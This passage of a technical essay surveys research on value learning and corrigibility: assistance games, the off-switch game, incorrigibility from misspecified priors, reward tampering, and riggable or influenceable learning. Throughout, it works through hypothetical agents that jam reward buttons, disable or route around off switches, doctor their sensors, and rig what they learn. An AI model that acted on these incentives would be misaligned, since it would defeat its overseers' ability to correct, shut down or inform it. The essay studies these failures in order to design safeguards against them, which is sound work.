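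Russell also helped develop the assistance game, a formal model that builds in this distinction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *a*ᴴ, the robot's action *a*ᴿ and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, though both players know how likely each of its values was at the start. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did.

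The robot's fixed objective is to maximize reward for the human, which is different from adopting her tastes. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. In this model the robot learns about θ from the human's actions, and pressing the button would be one of them.

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. In an example from the same paper, she makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each,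 the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

The robot can draw the right conclusion only if it understands her strategy. With the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas somebody who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly one half. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the robot's belief update depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it observes.

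A button press is evidence that the operator likes a number, but only because she would not have pressed the button for a number she disliked.

The best joint strategy requires the two players to coordinate in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. A real operator may press the button for reasons that the robot's model of her leaves out.

### What an honest button is worth

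Suppose a value-learning robot has ten steps left and believes there is an 80% chance that the operator wants primes and a 20% chance that she wants squares. Whichever it tries to write, it succeeds 70% of the time, and each number of the kind she wants is worth 1. She won't mark the board until the end, but she will answer one question. The robot can ask by holding up a slate with a 4 on it, and she will press the button if she wants squares and leave it alone if she wants primes. Asking takes one step, and the 4 on the slate doesn't count towards the total.

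If the robot writes primes from the start, it can expect 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6 useful numbers. If it asks first, it has nine steps left but knows what to write.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected useful numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Write primes for ten steps | 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Ask, then write what she wants | 9 × 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Jam the button, then write primes | 9 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 5.04 |
| Ask, jam the button, then write what she wants | 8 × 0.7 | 5.6 |

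The value-learning robot's best plan is to ask and leave the button alone. Jamming the button wastes a step whether the robot does it before or after asking, and jamming it before asking also destroys the robot's chance to find out what the operator wants. For the reward-seeking robot with the same success rate, an unnoticed jam was worth 9.

Asking is worthwhile only if the robot is unsure enough. If it gives probability *c* to primes, writing them at once is worth 7*c*, which exceeds the 6.3 it expects from asking when *c* is above 0.9. A robot that is 95% sure would therefore not ask. It would have no reason to jam the button either, since that would use up a step and put no extra primes on the board. With a hundred steps left, the robot has more reason to ask, and the threshold rises to 0.99, because a mistake about what the operator wants would spoil many more steps. The reward-seeking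 robot would instead have more reason to tamper if it had more steps left.

The operator's answers also have to be reliable. If she answers wrongly with probability *e*, asking her and acting on her answer is worth 6.3(1 − *e*). That falls below 5.6 if she is wrong more than one time in nine, and the robot then does better by writing primes and ignoring her.

None of this gives the robot a reason to preserve a button it no longer needs. Suppose that copper from the wire would make a better chalk holder, and that using a step to strip it out would raise the robot's success rate from 70% to 80%. The robot's best plan, worth 6.4, would then be to ask its question, strip the wire and write for eight steps. The operator would lose her button even though the robot wasn't trying to fake anything. If she changed her mind at step five, she couldn't tell the robot.

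### The off-switch game

An off switch can carry information in the same way as a reward button. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action whose utility to a human is *U*ₐ. The human knows *U*ₐ, but the robot does not. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

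Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +1 and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits and the human never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working, Δ, is the difference between waiting and its next best option, here 0.4. With a perfectly rational human, the general formula is

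$$\Delta=\min\{\,E[U_a\mid U_a>0]\,P(U_a>0),\;E[-U_a\mid U_a<0]\,P(U_a<0)\,\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e*, or 0.6 − *e*. The robot should wait as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If she is wrong half the time, her choice gives no information about the action, and waiting is worth only 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off in this way to being struck by lightning, which a robot has good reason to guard against.

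The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for it to defer to her. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +1, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth 0.99 − *e*, where *e* is the probability that she misjudges the action, so it waits only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only if she is less likely to misjudge the action than it is. If it is completely certain what she wants, it bypasses her if there is any chance she will make a mistake. Sometimes people would want this, since an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

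The paper also considers a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action with probability π(*U*ₐ) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*ₐ/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about *U*ₐ follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

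$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′ measures how sharply her willingness to allow an action rises with its utility, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is the benefit of consulting someone who knows more, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second part is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

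*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human sends a signal about her preferences and the robot interprets it with machine learning. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain what she wants. A learning system that produces a single best guess, with no measure of its uncertainty, may therefore disable the switch.

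Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced that value, and the reduction was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledge that in their model the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the action. Suppose instead that the robot could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good, and then decide. If finding out did not reduce the payoff, this plan would be worth 0.6 and waiting would be worth 0.6 − *e*, so the robot would disable the switch if there were any chance of human error. Likewise, a robot at the blackboard would have less use for the button if it could read the operator's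 notebook.

*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions that together guarantee that an assistance-game robot shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. The robot must be able to control whether it shuts down, the human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the robot must know everything the human has observed. The last condition is hard to meet, since people may want to stop a machine because they have noticed something it missed.

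### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game with an extra player, Nature, which draws the action's utility from a probability distribution known to both the human and the robot. In a real system, programmers would have to supply the robot's version of that distribution and could get it wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they do. In its main example, a robot can take a risky action or a safe one, and the human recommends one of them. The safe action is worth 1 to her. The risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A robot with the correct formula learns about θ from her recommendation and chooses well. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and uses 2 + 52θ. It calculates that the risky action is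 worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she recommends.

The faulty robot is just as uncertain about θ as the working one, and it updates on the human's advice in the same way. This doesn't help, because neither value of θ would make it choose the safe action. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Even if everything else goes right, the expected value is about −1.05.

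An off switch does not help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects more value from continuing than from shutting down. If obedience to the switch is hard-coded, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the human can shut it down, it takes that route and the expected value is negative again.

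Carey tries two fixes. The first is a large reward for shutting down, which makes the faulty robot stop but also stops the working one, so the game is worth nothing to the human. The second gives the robot, when it shuts down, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch would leave the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the robot slightly better off, perhaps because the robot can use parts of the shutdown mechanism for something else, as with the copper wire.

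He says that, with trivial changes, a wrong prior over what the human wants would cause the same problems. In the blackboard example, suppose the operator wants squares, but the programmers made the robot 95% sure that she wants primes. With ten steps left, the robot expects 6.65 useful numbers from writing primes at once and 6.3 from asking, so it doesn't ask, and she gets nothing she wants. With the earlier prior of 80%, it would have asked and produced 6.3 squares on average.

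It could be worse if she wanted cubes, which are not in the robot's pool. When the robot holds up the 4 and she doesn't press, it becomes certain that she wants primes. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero, so no later press could lead it to consider cubes. If she then reached for the off switch, the robot would think she was making a mistake.

Carey shows that this kind of failure is possible, not that it is common. In his first game, the expected value would be positive if the risky action's possible loss were less than 29 instead of 50. He also argues, more generally, that designers should expect some such error. To be safe by uncertainty alone, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems would use approximations, which can leave out the possibility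 that the human is trying to point out.

Testing the robot's model first may not catch the error. In one proposal Carey discusses, the robot follows human instructions for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. But suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as one, and the human always chooses the better one. The robot's predictions will appear perfect, but when the trial ends, it will perform the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to do so.

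Carey's preferred safeguard is a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override everything else. The robot should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it, even when the robot's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. He thought such a system could feasibly be described as an assistance game, but he did not construct one.

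## How a value learner can come to manipulate its own evidence

A value learner that believes the reward signal even after interfering with it can end up valuing every action exactly as a reward-seeking agent would. In a footnote to his 2011 paper, Dewey claimed that an agent whose beliefs obey the axioms of probability cannot purposefully make a utility function more probable. This does not hold for every value learner, but it does hold for one that correctly allows for its own interference with the signal, so that agent gains nothing by doctoring its evidence.

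### What the probability axioms guarantee

In the blackboard example, the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the operator wants primes and a 20% chance that she wants squares. It can hold up a 4 to ask whether she wants squares. If the robot asks and leaves the button alone, it has a 20% chance of becoming certain of squares and an 80% chance of ruling them out. Its later belief in squares will average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, which is also its belief now. The robot expects to learn something, but it has no reason to expect the answer to favor squares.

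The same holds for any agent that uses a single probability distribution both to predict histories and to interpret them. For every action *a*,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\,P(U\mid h,a)=P(U\mid a)$$

Dewey's claim also requires *P*(*U* | *a*) to equal *P*(*U*), meaning that the choice of action does not affect which utility function is right. The axioms do not guarantee this. *Reward function learning the learning process* discusses an agent whose goal depends on which of two levers it reaches. Once the agent has chosen a plan to reach the first lever, it can already be certain that its goal is the first one. As the axioms require, its beliefs then never drift in a predictable direction, but it has still chosen its goal by choosing its plan. The post therefore requires a learning process that is both Bayesian and independent of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

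This independence is a reasonable assumption at the blackboard, since jamming a button does not change which numbers the operator wants. If a robot with a complete model of the room jams the button and then holds up the 4, it learns nothing from the 1 it sees and still gives squares a 20% chance.

Now suppose the programmers gave the robot a simpler rule for learning: a 1 in the cell while the 4 is showing means that she wants squares. This rule ignores whether the button was jammed, but the robot can still predict what a strip of metal does to the wire, because that is ordinary physics. It therefore predicts that jamming the button will make it certain that she wants squares, so its later belief averages 1 instead of 0.2.

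Whether the robot makes use of this depends on whether one goal is easier than the other. Suppose it has ten steps left and succeeds 70% of the time when writing primes and 95% when writing squares. Jamming and asking each take one step.

| Plan | Value if the robot believes the cell | Value if it allows for the jam |
|---|---|---|
| Write primes at once | 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Ask, then write what she wants | 9 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 6.75 | 6.75 |
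| Jam the button, ask, then write squares | 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 | 8 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 1.52 |

The robot that trusts the cell's reading jams the button and fills the board with squares. It does this because it wants to produce useful numbers, and jamming the button lets it count squares as useful. A reward-seeking robot would instead want the 1 in the cell for its own sake.

### When the value learner equals the reward seeker

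Everitt and Hutter proved in 2016 how completely a value learner's protection can fail. They consider an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The agent has one set of beliefs, *B*, about what will happen, where *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of observing reward *r* in that state. A second set, *C*, covers the utility functions and starts from a prior *C*(*u*). When the agent sees reward *r* in state *s*, it keeps only the functions with *u*(*s*) = *r* and rescales their probabilities.

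This would be the correct way to learn from the inner reward, the verdict the judge actually gives. The agent cannot see the inner reward, so it puts the observed reward in its place. For each state and reward, it averages the utility of the state over the surviving functions:

$$\bar u(s,r)=\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

The value of an action is the average of these scores over the states and rewards that may follow it:

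$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r)$$

Every surviving function survived because it gives *s* the value *r*, so the score is *r* however the probability is shared among them. The value of the action is therefore

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,r$$

This is the expected observed reward, which is what the reward-seeking agent maximizes. The prior over utility functions has dropped out, so no choice of prior can change this result. But the derivation requires every reward the agent might see to fit at least one function in the pool, because otherwise there would be no functions left to average.

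The chess example has a pool of only two utility functions. The agent can bring about a neutral position or a loss, and it can also reprogram its reward sensor however it likes. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, but a loss is worth −1 under the true function, *u*₁, and 1 under the other, *u*₂. The agent starts out giving *u*₁ a probability of 2/3 and *u*₂ a probability of 1/3, so its beliefs already favor the true function.

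If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it observes a reward of 1 in a lost position. Since *u*₁ would have produced −1, Bayes' rule gives *u*₂ a probability of

$$\frac{\tfrac13\times1}{\tfrac23\times0+\tfrac13\times1}=1$$

and the agent values the loss by *u*₂ alone.

| Action | Observed reward | Later belief in *u*₂ | Value to this agent | Value by its starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
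| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1 or 1 | 0 or 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/3 |

The value learner deliberately loses, which makes it worse than a reward-seeking agent with the same powers for anyone who wants a decent game of chess. The reward seeker would fix its sensor at 1 whatever the position. The value learner also needs to lose, because a reward of 1 in the neutral position fits neither function in its pool. Everitt and Hutter assign a value of 0 to fixing the sensor at 1 in that position, since both functions do.

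The two sets of beliefs conflict when the sensor is doctored, because *B* predicts a 1 with certainty, while *C* gives a 1 in a lost position only a one in three chance. Everitt and Hutter describe a joint model that would remove this conflict by adding a distribution over the observed reward given both the state and the inner reward. With the sensor fixed at 1, this model predicts a 1 whatever the judge decides. Seeing the 1 would then leave *u*₂ at 1/3 and the loss at −1/3, so the agent would choose the neutral position.

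Everitt and Hutter think such a model would probably solve the wireheading problem directly, but fear that designers will find it too hard to specify in most contexts. The designers would have to identify the states with an altered sensor in the agent's own representation of the world, which may be unreadable. Everitt and Hutter instead restrict which actions the agent may take.

A joint model also protects only the parts of the channel it covers. A robot might correctly account for a bridged wire but treat every press by the operator as her honest verdict. It would then have no reason to touch the wire, but it could still gain by hanging a card in front of her eyes to control what she sees.

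The problem remains with sources of evidence other than the reward button. Everitt and Hutter point out that their framework also covers agents that learn by watching a person act or by asking her what to do. In these cases *r* stands for the person's action or advice, and an agent that can alter its camera can make her appear to prefer something easier. The assistance game rules this out by assuming that each player sees the other's actions.

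Another problem arises if the pool includes a utility function that equates the utility of a state with the reward the agent observes in it. Everitt and Hutter note that this function is always consistent with the observed reward, whether or not the agent has tampered, so the rewards alone cannot rule it out. If the function has enough weight, the agent has a reason to tamper even if doing so doesn't shift its beliefs. They suggest that the function's prior weight may be too small for this to matter, but they don't show that it is.

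### Choosing what to find out

An agent can also steer its learning without touching a sensor, by choosing which questions to ask. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent that must act on its current values while still learning what its values should be. Those values give it reasons to influence what it learns. It might put a question to the person most likely to give a convenient answer, or wait until that person is tired. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

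His example, "Cake or Death", is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask beforehand which function is correct.

In the naive version, the agent judges its future actions by its present beliefs. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 by those beliefs. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

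The agent avoids this mistake if it judges each future by the beliefs it would hold in that future. A cake is then worth 1 in the future where cake is right, and three deaths are worth 3 in the future where death is right. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. Armstrong thinks Dewey's paper mixes these two ways of judging.

This correction does not fix the sophisticated version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its learning rule changes its beliefs about values only when somebody tells it the answer. It can make one cake or kill three people. If it asks, it will make the cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly split between cake and death, so killing three people has an expected value of 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death,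 asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to hear the answer.

No sensor is faulty in this case, and nobody lies. The agent's factual beliefs already contain the answer, but its beliefs about values have not caught up. Armstrong therefore asks for what he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function *u* and every action *a*, the probability that *u* is correct must have the same average after the action as it has now:

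$$E[P(C(u)\mid a)]=P(C(u))$$

Here *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct function. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" would already have to believe that cake is correct, so it could not gain by staying silent.

Even conservation of expected ethics is not strict enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other but won't know which is easy until just before it acts. If it asks nothing about values, it makes three of whichever turns out to be easy and values the result at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it knows that a reliable informant would answer "the moral value is the hard one". After asking, it would make one of the hard thing, worth only 1, so it avoids the informant. This does not violate conservation of expected ethics. The agent does not know which task is hard, so the probability it expects to assign to cake is 50% whether or not it asks.

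Armstrong's final condition requires the averages to match given any fact *h*, such as the fact that death is easy. The agent knows that if death is easy, asking would reduce its belief in death to zero, so in that case it must give death zero probability even without asking. This closes the loophole, but Armstrong does not know how to build such an agent and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

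He offers a cruder alternative, in which the programmers can switch the agent from one utility function to another and compensate it for the difference. When a switch replaces *u* with *v*, the agent's new utility is

$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u)$$

The expected values depend on whether the switch goes through (*u* → *v*) or fails (*u* → *u*). Suppose the robot expects 7 from writing primes and 9.5 from writing squares. When the programmers switch it to squares, they subtract 9.5 and add 7, so it expects 7 either way and has no reason to provoke the switch, prevent it, or keep the switching mechanism working. Until the switch, it would give up any number of future squares for a slight gain in primes.

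### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to see a private section, and that checks entitlement by asking for a password. The bot has a reason to reveal the password while nominally asking for it. It is supposed to find out whether the user is entitled to enter, but revealing the password determines the answer.

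*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such cases. Its "reward functions" assign a number to each complete history, as Dewey's utility functions do. A learning process, ρ, assigns a probability to each reward function *R* given each complete history *h*. If designers tell an agent to maximize the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that function is, but if they tell it to maximize whichever one the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write that function itself.

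A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the correct reward function and the agent learns about it only by working out which environment it is in. In symbols, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions then affect how much it discovers but not what there is to discover.

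A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy π has no effect on the average reward function it expects to learn. From any point in the history onward, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy. If it isn't, the process is riggable, and the agent can push its learning in a direction it prefers. A commenter on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* likens the difference to that between an individual and an average treatment effect. With an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions would not change the correct goal in any single case. With an unriggable one, they may change it in individual cases as long as the changes cancel out on average.

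Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both properties with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The banker's reward function pays 10 and the doctor's pays 1. Everything depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the parents are certain to agree, but the child does not know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
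- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask settles its career.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks its reward function by picking a parent.

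Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, and that the child still knows she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the banker's function | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| Value under the doctor's function | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Function the child ends up with | Banker's | Doctor's |
| Value the child compares | 9 | 1 |

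The child knows that asking the father is better whether it turns out to want to be a banker or a doctor. It asks the mother anyway, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned, without changing the structure of the process, so that the optimal agent does make one. A riggable learner won't necessarily behave as badly as the child, but only its particular reward functions, not the way it learns, would prevent it.

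### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because if the agent is only finding out which environment it is in, its later beliefs must average out to its present ones, as they did for the robot that asked honestly. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, but for any such process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same optimal behavior, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

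That equivalence is less reassuring than it may seem. In one of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip will decide whether it plays white or black. Normally it is rewarded when its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rewards so that it is rewarded when its side loses. Either way, each reward function has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 99% when it tries to lose, reversing the rewards raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.99.

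By the theorem, some uninfluenceable learner would behave in the same way, but its reward functions may be ones that nobody intended. In the example of the independent parents, the equivalent learner takes the correct reward function in a world where both parents say "banker" to be 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that a process that is unriggable but influenceable generally becomes riggable if the agent can gain extra information. If the child with independent parents overhears that its mother favors banking and its father medicine, the odds are no longer even, and the child can get the answer it prefers by choosing which parent to ask.

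### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the example, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn carried a penalty of 0.1. Until the agent asked a parent, its learning rule gave the two careers equal weight. For comparison, they trained a second agent for which the correct career was whatever the mother would say if asked, which they took as the true standard.

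| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Value by its own rule | True value | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

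The standard agent, which was trained, showed the same problem that "Cake or Death" shows by calculation. When the parents disagreed, it asked the mother a question whose answer it could already predict, because the money would count in full only after she answered. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them, because the money was worth 4.9 to it without an answer (half the full value, minus the penalty for one turn), and asking either parent would have left it with a doctor's reward.

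When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. Its learning rule treated his answer as equal to the mother's, so by its own measure it lost nothing when they disagreed. By the true standard, it then went to the wrong square and received only the penalties for its steps.

The experiments are tiny, and the researchers wrote the faulty learning rule themselves. The results show that an agent trained by ordinary trial and error will learn to exploit a riggable rule, but not how often designers would write one by accident. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, warns that even a process as innocent-sounding as updating a prior on evidence can allow manipulation.

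An uninfluenceable learning process does not guarantee good behavior either. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a reward function that measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. The agent may be unable to change the probability that this function is correct, but if it is correct, the agent has an incentive to force the teacher's face into a smile.

The requirement that people be able to correct a machine while it runs is the hardest to reconcile with these definitions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if humans can modify a learning process at run time, it is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can affect what the humans do. *Value learners and wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether the agent would gain expected utility by pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. An uninfluenceable process would avoid this incentive,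 but its designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

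## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

A robot that jams its button and then holds up a 4 is certain that it will see a 1 in the memory cell, even though it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the operator wants squares. With a working button, the robot's expectations about what it will see would match its beliefs about the operator. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed a value learner that may not take any action that would make these expectations differ from these beliefs.

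### The consistency constraint

The agent has the two sets of beliefs that came into conflict when the chess player doctored its sensor: *B*, about what will happen, and *C*, about the utility functions. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total probability of the utility functions that give *s* the value *r*. Everitt and Hutter call an action *a* consistency-preserving if, for every reward *r* and every state *s*,

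$$B(s\mid a)>0\;\Rightarrow\;B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, the agent predicts each reward with exactly the probability that its beliefs about utility functions imply. The designers assume that the two probabilities match wherever the sensor has not been tampered with, so actions that leave the sensor alone are allowed. The designers only need to be able to get both probabilities from the agent, and don't have to list the ways of tampering or find the sensor inside the agent's representation of the world.

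The agent then picks the permitted action with the highest value, still scoring each outcome by the beliefs it would hold afterwards. For any state that a permitted action might lead to, its average later belief in a utility function *u* is

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

The constraint lets *C* replace *B*, and Bayes' rule supplies the fraction. The two *C*(*r* | *s*) terms cancel, and the remaining probabilities *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) add up to 1. The value of a permitted action is therefore

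$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The constraint makes the formula depend only on states and prior beliefs, whereas without it the prior over utility functions dropped out and only the observed reward remained. The agent can still learn, because the constraint fixes only the average of its later beliefs, so the reward it actually sees can move them either way.

In the chess example, the agent thinks a loss is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The constraint forbids the agent from losing with its sensor fixed at 1, because it would then be certain of observing a 1. Losing without fixing the sensor still has an expected value of −1/3, and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent now chooses the neutral position.

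The agent is still allowed to fix its sensor at 0 in the neutral position, because both utility functions predict a 0 there, but it gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and Hutter say that after a loss the agent could also fix its sensor at 0 or swap 1 with −1, but by their own definition neither action is consistent with these priors. Both utility functions rule out a 0 after a loss, and the swapped sensor would show a 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The agent makes the same choice whether or not these two actions are allowed.

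The design assumes that the observed reward is the one the judge gave. Everitt and Hutter defend this assumption by arguing that sensors are rarely altered by accident, and that an agent with nothing to gain from tampering won't spend effort on it. Their argument doesn't rule out tampering by other people.

Having the agent maximize the last formula directly causes problems over several steps. If it always used its original prior, it would never learn. If it instead adopted new beliefs after each step, its objective would keep changing, and it would have reason to avoid learning so that its later actions would serve its present objective.

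### A toy experiment and the missing prior

Everitt and Hutter tested the constraint in a model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The model had ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, the integers from −3 to 3. The agent could move directly to any state.

The agent first had to find a prior over the utility functions that was consistent with its reward predictions, using two states with honest sensors. In such a state, the predicted probability of each reward must equal the total prior probability of the functions that give that reward. Each state therefore gives seven equations for the ten unknown prior probabilities, and two well-chosen states were enough to solve for them.

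A reward-seeking agent always moved to a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered the prior to high precision and chose only permitted actions. Under most settings, every permitted action led to a state with an accurate sensor. However, the researchers built the agent's reward predictions from a correct model of the sensors, so the experiment confirms the algebra but does not show that a trained system would predict its rewards this well.

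The theorem covers one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. It also assumes that a consistent prior exists, that somebody supplies it or extracts it from states known to be honest, and that at least one action passes the test. They don't know how much protection remains if the two sets of beliefs match only approximately. The constraint must hold in every state that has any chance of occurring, so read literally, it would forbid an arm movement with a one in a million chance of knocking the sensor loose. They suggest requiring it only on average over states, but haven't shown that this would work.

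### Three ways to judge a rewritten goal

An agent that can reach its own program might change its utility function instead of its evidence. In a companion paper from the same year, Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which an agent could evaluate such a change. In their model, every action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have next. The value *Q* of an action is

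$$\begin{aligned}Q_{\text{hedonistic}}&=E[\,u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\Q_{\text{ignorant}}&=E[\,u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi}\,]\\Q_{\text{realistic}}&=E[\,u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]\end{aligned}$$

Here *u*ₜ is the agent's present utility function and *u*ₜ₊₁ is the one it is about to adopt. *V* is the value of everything that follows, and γ discounts that value because it comes later. The superscript on *V* shows which policy the agent expects to choose its later actions, either its present policy π or the policy πₜ₊₁ it will actually have. The subscript *t* on *V* means that the agent still judges what follows by its present utility function.

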